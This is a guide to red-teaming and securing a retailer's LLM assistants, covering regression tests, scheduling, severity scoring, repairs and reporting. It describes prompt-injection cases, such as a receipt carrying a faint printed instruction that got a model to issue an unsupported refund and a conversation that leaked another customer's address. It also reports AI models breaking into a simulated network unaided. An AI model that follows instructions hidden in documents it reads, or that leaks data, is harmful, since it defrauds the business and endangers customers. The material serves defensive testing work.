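| Incident or near miss | Staff find a refund they can't explain | Reproduce it, then look for variations |
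| Newly published attack | Researchers find a new way to hide text in images | Try it on every system that reads images |

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, suggests matching the amount of testing to the size of the change. Switching to another model provider, or changing what a feature is for, might call for every stored test and a new red-team exercise. A minor change to the instructions might need only some of the stored tests, plus monitoring.

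It is hard to know which changes are minor. Zhou also warns that small changes to instructions or retrieval can significantly affect a system's output. Stored attacks are cheap enough that the retailer can run them all after any change, and then only has to decide whether people need to test as well. If it has 200 stored attacks, tries each one 20 times and pays 2p a reply, a full run costs £80.

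A trigger works only if someone notices the event. The developers can set their release software to run the stored attacks whenever anyone edits the instructions. A provider may send notice of a new model to whoever opened the account, and that person could have left, so a shared address is safer. New attacks appear too often for the retailer to try them all, so someone on the head of security's team can check whether any listed system reads the kind of material involved. For example, if none of the systems accepts audio, they can ignore an attack hidden in audio.

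### Turning a finding into a regression test

Zhou published the framework in January 2026 for software in regulated fields such as healthcare, using an assistant in a clinical research platform as the example. Testers first look for attacks that work, then turn some of these into repeatable tests and add them to a frozen set. The set is run again whenever the model, instructions or retrieval method changes, or when the documents have a major update. The results are compared with earlier ones to find newly broken rules rather than changes in wording, which will vary anyway.

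Suppose the October testers uploaded a receipt with a faint instruction printed on it and got an £85 refund for a kettle the customer had never bought. The attack worked in 3 attempts out of 20. To make it a regression test, the retailer would:

1. store the receipt, the fictional customer's orders and the rest of the conversation, so that a program can replay them
2. write a pass condition that a program can check, such as no payment in the simulated ledger without a matching purchase
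3. add variants with the instruction reworded or moved, in case the repair only blocks the original image
4. run the test before the repair, to confirm that the attack still works, and again afterwards
5. add the test to the set that runs after every change

One replay isn't enough, because an attack that works 15% of the time usually fails. It takes 19 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Twenty replays are therefore about right for this receipt, but they would have about an 80% chance of missing an attack that works 1% of the time.

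A rule that any successful attempt blocks a release can also be too strict. A full run of the retailer's set makes 4,000 attempts. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, at least one would succeed in 98% of runs, and developers would look for a way round the rule. The retailer can keep the strict rule for outcomes that code should prevent, such as an unsupported refund. For outcomes that depend on the model's behaviour, such as a misleading summary on the staff screen, it needs to agree a limit on successful attempts beforehand.

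Zhou doesn't prescribe such limits, and acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organisations. Whether it reduces incidents is therefore unknown.

A frozen set of attacks also becomes less useful over time. Once the developers have fixed every weakness it exposes, a perfect score shows only that the old attacks still fail. Zhou recommends periodically adding newly discovered attacks. The retailer could also hide some attacks from the developers to test whether a repair works on examples they haven't seen.

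### Calendars, triggers, automated tests and monitoring

| Approach | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | Small changes that have added up; new attacks that people think of | Weaknesses introduced soon after a test | Testers' time, known in advance |
| Tests after changes | Weaknesses introduced by a known change | Changes nobody reports; slow improvement in attackers' methods | Testers' time, hard to predict |
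| Continuous automated tests | Old weaknesses that return; unannounced changes to the model | Attacks unlike those in the stored set | Model use, and time to read the results |
| Live monitoring | Real attacks and unusual behaviour | Weaknesses nobody has tried; attacks that look like ordinary use | Staff time spent on alerts |

devansh argues that an organisation that tests once a year accumulates risk for the other 364 days. The playbook recommends automated attacks after every model update, and expert tests quarterly or twice a year. Giving all twelve of the retailer's systems a ten-day expert test every quarter would take 480 person-days, enough work for more than two full-time testers. The handbook chatbot doesn't justify that effort, so the frequency should depend on the tier.

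Automated tests can run much more often. A nightly run of 1,000 attempts on the refund assistant would cost £20, or £7,300 a year, and could reveal an unannounced model change by the next morning. A weekly run would cost about £1,000 a year but might take seven days to reveal the same change.

Monitoring shows what real users and attackers do. Zhou suggests tracking users' feedback, the kinds of questions they ask and how often the model refuses. A sudden fall in refusals could be the first sign that a provider has changed something. But monitoring detects an attack only once it has begun, and a month without alerts could mean that nobody attacked or that the alarms failed.

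Alerts also take time to read. If the assistant has 20,000 conversations a month and the alarm wrongly flags 1% of them, staff have 200 false alerts to check. At five minutes each, that takes about 27 working days a year. Setting the alarm to flag fewer conversations would save some of this time but miss more attacks.

### Whether one test a year is enough

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help or a deliberately planted route. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median as 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

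The test conditions helped the models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, roughly the access of an attacker who already had a foothold. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, and the network was smaller than most companies'. The result therefore doesn't show that someone with the public version could break into the retailer.

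It also concerns networks rather than chatbots. For the refund assistant, it matters most for the login, endpoints and databases around the model. CodeWall's agent got into McKinsey's platform through parts like these.

The strongest argument against yearly tests is how quickly models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A company that held its yearly test in July would not learn how well its defences hold up against the newer model's methods until the following July.

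Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimates of how fast the hacking tasks that models can complete are getting longer, measured by the time a human expert would take. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to every 4.7 months. Between yearly tests, the length would nearly triple at the slower rate and grow almost sixfold at the faster one.

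Attackers may have to wait for a model that matches the best ones at hacking and has no safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the provider's filters, but in AISI's 2025 evaluations these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones at hacking. If that gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, an open-weight model would match it between May and September 2027, before a system tested this December was due for its next yearly test. AISI later measured a narrower gap, but cautioned that this couldn't predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in capability.

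Criminals already use weaker models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says the NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. This supports frequent scanning and fast patching more than extra red-team exercises, particularly as large suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

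One expert test a year is probably enough for the retailer's stock assistant if it rarely changes and the retailer keeps scanning and updating the software around it. The refund assistant needs testing more often because it pays out money, takes text from strangers and changed twice in a few months.

### The retailer's year

This calendar and budget for the following year are illustrative. The figures are in person-days, so two people could complete a ten-day test in one working week. A test of that length is less work than the October test because the endpoint list, fictional customers and stored attacks already exist.

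| Work | Calculation | Person-days | Cost at £1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund and mailbox assistants | 2 systems × 2 tests × 10 days | 40 | £40,000 |
| Payroll assistant, stock assistant, complaint sorter and meeting transcriber | 4 systems × 1 test × 4 days | 16 | £16,000 |
| The other six systems | 6 systems × half a day | 3 | £3,000 |
| Held for triggered tests | | 15 | £15,000 |
| Total | | 74 | £74,000 |

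The testers test the mailbox assistant in January and July, and the refund assistant in April and early October. The October test leaves time for repairs before Christmas. They also test one middle-tier system each quarter. A tester spends half a day on each of the six low-risk systems, confirming that its entry is still correct and trying a few attacks.

Of the fifteen days held for triggered tests, testing a new model might take three and testing a new feature might take five. If the days run out, the retailer should postpone a middle-tier test rather than launch an untested change to the refund assistant.

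The £1,000 rate is an assumption. DSIT's market study found that some providers charge by the day, but that prices depend heavily on the client and the work. The retailer should therefore replace this figure with its own quotes. Every £100 increase in the rate adds £7,400 to the total. The budget leaves out repairs, monitoring, monthly scans and the cost of using the model.

The retailer can save more by making a system less dangerous than by negotiating the rate. If it had removed images and links from the mailbox assistant's summaries before the year began, and confirmed that data had no other way out, the assistant would have been in the middle tier and needed one four-day test instead of two ten-day tests. The total would have fallen to 58 days, or £58,000.

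### Staff, outside firms and bug bounties

Employees know how the refund function works and can start testing on the day a model changes. But they may share the developers' assumptions or hesitate to embarrass a colleague. The 74 days are about a third of a working year, so one trained employee could do the work alongside other security work. That person would probably cost less per day than an outside firm, but someone who tests only the retailer's systems gets little practice with attacks seen elsewhere.

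An outside firm brings that wider experience and has no colleagues at the retailer to protect, although it may want to be hired again. It also has to spend part of each visit learning the system, and may not be available when the provider suddenly replaces a model.

Buyers should ask how much of the work people will do themselves. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, describes a CREST survey of 26 firms that provide threat-led tests, mainly relevant to financial services. Of these, 81% used AI beyond experimentation, most commonly for reporting and assessment. None of the 11 regulated firms that answered a question about autonomy let AI run tests by itself. And 92% of respondents thought a firm needs a client's explicit approval before sharing the client's information with an outside AI service, so the retailer should settle this in the contract.

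A bug bounty can attract people with unusual skills, and the retailer pays no rewards if they find nothing. But outsiders choose what to examine, usually without seeing the standing instructions or logs, and if no reports arrive, it may only be because nobody looked. Employees also have to sort real flaws from duplicates and screenshots of silly chatbot replies. The retailer should offer a bounty only after a planned test has found the obvious problems, and should give participants a copy of the system with simulated payments.

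Staff can sensibly handle the triggered tests, the stored attacks and the half-day checks, while an outside firm tests each top-tier assistant once a year, which takes 20 of the 74 days. The retailer can add a bounty later if it has someone to read the reports.

### Who can delay a launch

Zhou recommends having different people build and check a feature, and deciding in advance which test results will block a release. Without such rules, even a well-designed test may not lead to any changes.

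The retailer's head of security should be able to delay any launch if a test produces one of the five serious outcomes in the scope document, or if a required test hasn't taken place. The manager responsible for the launch date shouldn't be able to overrule that decision. Outside testers should report their findings and leave the decision to the retailer.

The head of security has a bias too, because a breach would bring more blame than a late launch. The directors should therefore be able to overrule a delay, provided one of them signs a record of the risk and the date by which the retailer will deal with it.

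A failed test often needn't delay the whole launch. If the receipt uploads fail their test, the rest of the assistant can go live without them. The retailer can't delay a provider's retirement of a model, but if the replacement fails its test, the retailer can keep the chat window open, switch off the refund function and have staff handle refunds until the problem is fixed.

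## Ranking, repairing and reporting what is found

Suppose the October testers report two serious weaknesses in the refund assistant. One is the doctored receipt, which got an £85 refund in 3 of 20 attempts. The other is an address leak: a tester logged in as one fictional customer got the assistant to reveal another's address in 2 of 200 long conversations. The developers can start on only one this week. If they go by success rates alone, they will start with the receipt, when they should start with the address leak.

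### Rating a finding that works only some of the time

A rating should combine the harm a successful attack would do, the chance that at least one succeeds in the number of attempts an attacker can make, and the access the attacker needs.

| | Doctored receipt | Another customer's address |
|---|---|---|
| Measured success rate | 15% | 1% |
| Attempts an attacker can afford | 5, before the retailer blocks the account | 500, using a script over a weekend |
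| Chance of at least one success | 56% | Over 99% |
| Access needed | A customer account | A customer account |
| Harm | Up to £100 each time, repeatable with new accounts | Loss of privacy and possible danger, repeatable for other customers |
| Rating | High | Critical |

To get these ratings, the retailer first grades the harm as low, medium, high or critical. It lowers the rating by one level if the chance of a success is below 50%, or by two if it is below 5%. It lowers the rating by another level if the attack needs access that few outsiders could get, such as a staff login. Neither finding qualifies for a reduction. The cut-offs are judgement calls, so the retailer should set them before it sees any results.

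Limiting each account to five long conversations would cut the chance of a leak to just under 5% and lower the rating to medium, provided accounts are hard to open.

Small samples make the ratings uncertain. Three successes in 20 attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 38%, which puts the chance of at least one success in five attempts between 15% and 91%. That range includes the 50% cut-off, so the testers should use the higher rating until they have made more attempts.

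### CVSS and OWASP's score for agents

Security teams usually rate weaknesses from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An analyst picks a value for each of several metrics, such as whether the attack works over a network and how badly it affects confidentiality, and a formula produces the score. Scores from 7 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9 or more are critical. The official specification is *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), published by FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams.

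CVSS does not record an attack's success rate. Its attack complexity metric explicitly excludes the number of attempts an attacker needs. The attack requirements metric covers attacks that may need repeating, but it has only two values. It could separate an attack that nearly always works from one that doesn't, but it would give the same value to attacks that succeed 15% and 1% of the time.

The score also leaves out financial losses and the number of customers affected, so an £85 fraud could get the same score as an £85,000 one. FIRST tells organisations to consider these factors separately, so part of the problem is that people use the score alone.

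In *SkillVetBench* (2026), for example, data-exposing add-ons for AI agents had an average CVSS score of only 1.84. A language model acting as judge still marked them as suspicious, because the danger came from written instructions that caused data to leave the system, not from faulty code. The benchmark promotes this kind of judge, so the difference doesn't prove that CVSS was wrong. Established methods can also give different ratings. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated one attack as medium under an older version of CVSS and low under OWASP's general risk rating, which also accounts for how skilled the attacker must be.

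OWASP has drafted a score for AI agents, called AIVSS, and released version 0.8 in March 2026. It starts with the CVSS score and raises it according to ten features of the agent, each marked 0, 0.5 or 1:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten marks ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the attack, 0.97 if a working example exists and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or missing safeguards to 0.67 for strong, tested ones.

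Suppose the doctored receipt has a CVSS score of 5.3, which OWASP's worked examples give to a flaw that an ordinary user can trigger and that slightly affects data integrity. The refund assistant might score 5 out of 10 for its features. It gets full marks for paying refunds without approval, letting ordinary language drive its tools and keeping notes between conversations, half marks for four other features, and none for the remaining three. The uplift is 4.7 × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 2.3, so the final score is 7.6, which is high. Strong safeguards would reduce it to 5.1, which is medium.

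AIVSS gives the same flaw a higher score in a system that can pay out money. But it doesn't account for a measured success rate either, so the receipt would score 7.6 whether it worked 15% or 1% of the time. Even the best safeguards lower a score by only a third, a limit that OWASP calls provisional. OWASP also warns against averaging scores because the steps between them aren't equal, yet its formula adds and multiplies them.

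The retailer can use CVSS for ordinary software flaws, such as an endpoint with no login check, which its developers already know how to rank. For attacks on the model, it would do better to use its own rating and record each attack's success rate and number of attempts beside it.

### Sorting a long list

An automated tester may produce hundreds of possible findings. *AI pentesting in 2026* asked practitioners whether their teams could check more than 500 AI-generated findings from a single engagement. Only 20.3% had a workflow for this, while 38.6% said the volume would strain the team and 29.7% called it unmanageable. Among teams running fewer than five tests a month, 4% had a workflow and 55% found the workload unmanageable. Pentest-Tools.com treats the comparison by testing frequency as a rough trend because few respondents tested very often.

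These figures cover weaknesses that AI tools report in any kind of software, not only in AI systems. They still matter to the retailer, which plans only 14 tests a year but may use automated testers for some of them. One respondent spent two days sorting 300 findings from an AI tool and judged 250 to be junk. Checking 500 candidate findings at ten minutes each would take about 83 hours, more than the working hours in a ten-day test.

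A program can shorten the list by replaying each attack many times and dropping those that show no effect in the ledger or database log. Someone can then group the remaining findings by cause, since a single repair can stop forty receipts that exploit the same missing check.

Language models can't yet safely replace the person who assigns severity ratings. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested models on 240 bug reports with CVSS ratings that vendors had confirmed. The models tended to err in particular directions, so combining several models' answers may not cancel out the errors. Misreading a single metric can also change a finding's severity level.

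### Repairs, from weakest to strongest

| Repair | On the refund assistant | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded instructions | Tell the model to ignore instructions on receipts | The model follows the receipt anyway |
| Guardrail | Reject receipts that seem to contain instructions | The attacker rewords the text |
| Human approval | Staff approve refunds claimed with a receipt | Busy staff approve without checking |
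| Fewer permissions | Let the database account read only the logged-in customer's orders | Attacks still work within the remaining permissions |
| Separating untrusted text from tools | Let code decide refunds, using the order record | The code contains a mistake |

The first two repairs are quick and can make attacks rarer. However, David C is wary of filters that look for known phrases, and advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

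Human approval works only if staff look at the receipt and the order record themselves, because the attacker's text may have influenced the model's summary. It is also expensive. If customers claim 200 refunds a day and each check takes three minutes, the checks take ten hours of staff time a day. The retailer could check only refunds above £50, but attackers would soon keep their claims below that limit.

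Reducing permissions is the right repair for the leaked address. If the database blocks access to another customer's order, the model never receives the address and no conversation can extract it.

The receipt flaw needs a design change because the assistant has to read text from strangers. A model with no tools could read each receipt and pass on only an order number, a date and a total. Code would check the format of all three, find the order, and confirm that this customer bought the item and hasn't already had a refund. An instruction printed on the receipt then couldn't reach the refund function. The assistant would be less flexible, since a customer returning a gift without an order number would have to speak to staff. David C points developers to two 2025 papers on designs that limit prompt injection, one by Debenedetti and colleagues and one by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues.

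When most of a finding's AIVSS score comes from the uplift, OWASP similarly advises restricting the agent's tools, memory or independence, because patching the original flaw will do little to reduce the risk.

### When a repair is complete

David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully removed, and compares it to an older problem called the confused deputy, in which an attacker tricks a program into using privileges that the attacker lacks. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable". In the worst case, an attacker could do as much harm through prompt injection as with direct access to the system's tools.

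The retailer can use that worst case to judge a repair. The testers bypass the model and call the refund function themselves, with any values a fooled model might send. If they can't get a wrongful payment, the retailer closes the finding, even if the model still follows instructions in a receipt. If the repair is only a new instruction or filter, the finding stays open at a lower rating. Findings about what the assistant tells people, such as a misleading summary on the staff screen, will usually stay open too, because no function call decides the outcome.

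Someone other than the developer who made the repair should retest it, using the original attack and new versions written with knowledge of the repair. Twenty failed attempts aren't enough for a repair that depends on the model, because they are consistent with a true success rate of up to 14%, barely below the original 15%. The tester should also submit genuine receipts, including creased and faded ones, to check that honest customers still get their money.

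If the retailer accepts a remaining risk, a director should sign a record of it. The record includes the attack's measured success rate and the number of attempts, the largest plausible loss, the safeguards in place and an expiry date. The acceptance ends early if the retailer introduces a new model or tool, because the measured rate no longer applies. A director can reasonably accept a small loss of the retailer's own money, but signing doesn't remove the retailer's legal duty to protect customers' addresses.

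### How many serious findings get fixed

Organisations had fixed 38% of the high-risk findings from tests of language-model applications, the lowest share for any type of test, according to Cobalt's April 2026 press release *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*. The figure covers only high-risk findings, although Muncaster reported it as a share of all language-model vulnerabilities. High-risk findings made up 32% of findings in AI tests, compared with 12% across all tests.

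The share fixed has risen from 21% a year earlier, according to *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), a summary by Cyentia Institute, the research firm that analysed Cobalt's data. The summary also reports that the typical organisation fixes 86% of its high-risk findings, whereas the 38% appears to be a share of all organisations' findings pooled. The previous year's figures allow a fairer comparison. Business Wire's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* reported that firms had fixed 21% of serious findings in language-model applications and 69% of serious findings overall.

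Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) slightly exaggerates the problem when it says that two serious AI vulnerabilities remain open for every one fixed. With 62% open and 38% fixed, the ratio is about 1.6. The data covers five years, and most of the AI tests are probably recent, so developers have had less time to fix what those tests found. The press release doesn't define "fixed", which could mean that an attack became impossible or only that it became rarer.

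Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, attributes the low rate largely to flaws in the models themselves, which customers often can't fix. CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe than legacy software* (2026) quotes two other explanations. Adrian Furtuna, founder of Pentest-Tools.com, said developers know how to fix SQL injection but have no established procedure for prompt injection, so they hesitate even when the severity is clear. Benny Lakunishok, who runs the security company Zero Networks, blamed ownership split among engineering, legal, procurement and other teams. The retailer can't retrain its rented model, but it can change the refund function, so Ollmann's explanation wouldn't justify leaving the receipt attack open.

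Organisations with standing programmes seem to repair flaws faster. Cyentia Institute found that organisations testing continuously were 4.5 times as likely to fix critical findings within three days as those testing for compliance or ad hoc. Cobalt has a commercial interest in that result, and companies that choose continuous testing may also have more developers available for repairs.

### Reports to the provider, customers and managers

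As soon as the testers confirm the receipt attack, the head of security should search the logs back to July, when receipt uploads began, for signs that anyone has already used it. The head of security should do the same for the leaked address. If a real customer's data has reached a stranger, UK law generally requires the retailer to tell the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put the customer at risk. If the risk is high, the retailer must also tell the customer.

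If the attack also works on the model outside the retailer's system, the retailer should report it to the model's provider, because other companies may be exposed. Majumdar and colleagues recommend standard report forms and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. They also propose coordination centres that would pass each report to everyone affected, such as organisations that subscribe to alerts about a particular model. Until such centres are common, the retailer should send the provider the exact record, with any personal data removed, and agree with the provider when either side may publish.

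Business customers such as the payment company need less detail. Their summary should give the dates, testers, version tested, scope, and number of findings fixed and still open at each level, but leave out working attacks. The retailer's directors need to know what could happen, what it would cost and which decision the head of security wants from them.

### Measuring the programme

| Measure | How to game it | How to make that harder |
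|---|---|---|
| Share of systems tested | Leave systems off the list, or give each a token test | Report each tier separately, and count only tests since the last change |
| Time to repair | Fix the easy findings and leave the rest open, or lower their ratings | Include open findings, and have someone else approve any lower rating |
| Retest failures | Replay only the original attack | Require new versions of the attack |
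| Weaknesses first found by outsiders | Make reporting difficult, or dismiss reports as duplicates | Publish a contact address, and have someone outside the team review dismissed reports |

Time to repair is the easiest of these to misread. If the retailer fixes four of its ten serious findings in five days each and leaves the other six open for 200 days, its mean time to repair is five days, because the calculation ignores open findings. Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) recommends using the half-life, the time it takes to fix half of all findings. The retailer's half-life is more than 200 days, because it has fixed only four of the ten. Among Cobalt's customers, the half-life for high-risk findings was 10 days for the best performers and 249 days for the slowest tenth.

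A worse figure can also reflect progress. Muncaster reported that the mean time to fix AI findings rose from 19 to 36 days, which Cobalt attributed to teams starting work on harder problems. Retest failures will rise when testers get better at varying their attacks, and outsiders will find more weaknesses after the retailer opens a bug bounty.

The directors should also check the figures with the people who do the repairs. In the survey that accompanied Cobalt's data, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of practitioners agreed.

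### Whether red teaming is a show of safety

The retailer could put "independently red-teamed" on its website after the October test, and few shoppers would ask what the testers had attacked or whether anyone had fixed the problems they found. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed research and recent industry exercises and found no settled meaning for "red teaming". They accept that it can be useful, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

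Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that such exercises have made developers' safety claims acceptable without giving the guarantees people want. They draw on a problem in software testing: even a simple program can have too many paths to test them all, so testers try a sample and predict how the rest will behave. That prediction depends on assumptions about the untested paths, and predicting a model's untested replies requires similar assumptions. The argument concerns companies that develop models, but it also applies to the refund assistant's conversations. It applies much less to a short refund function that checks every payment against the order record.

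Publishing the scope of a test, using independent testers and tracking repairs answer part of the criticism. A published scope would let the payment company see that the October testers attacked receipts and refunds but didn't check ordinary wrong answers. Independent testers have less reason to protect a launch date, although a client who pays them can still pressure them. Tracking repairs shows whether the test changed anything. Majumdar and colleagues say that red teaming is "merely a performative exercise" without a process for prioritising, fixing and checking findings.

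These practices can't prove that no weakness remains. A company can also publish a narrow scope knowing that most readers will notice only the word "independent". And the practices come too late to inform the decision to build the system. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to ask, before development starts, whether a problem needs AI. At the retailer, a web form connected to the order records could handle many refunds without a language model.
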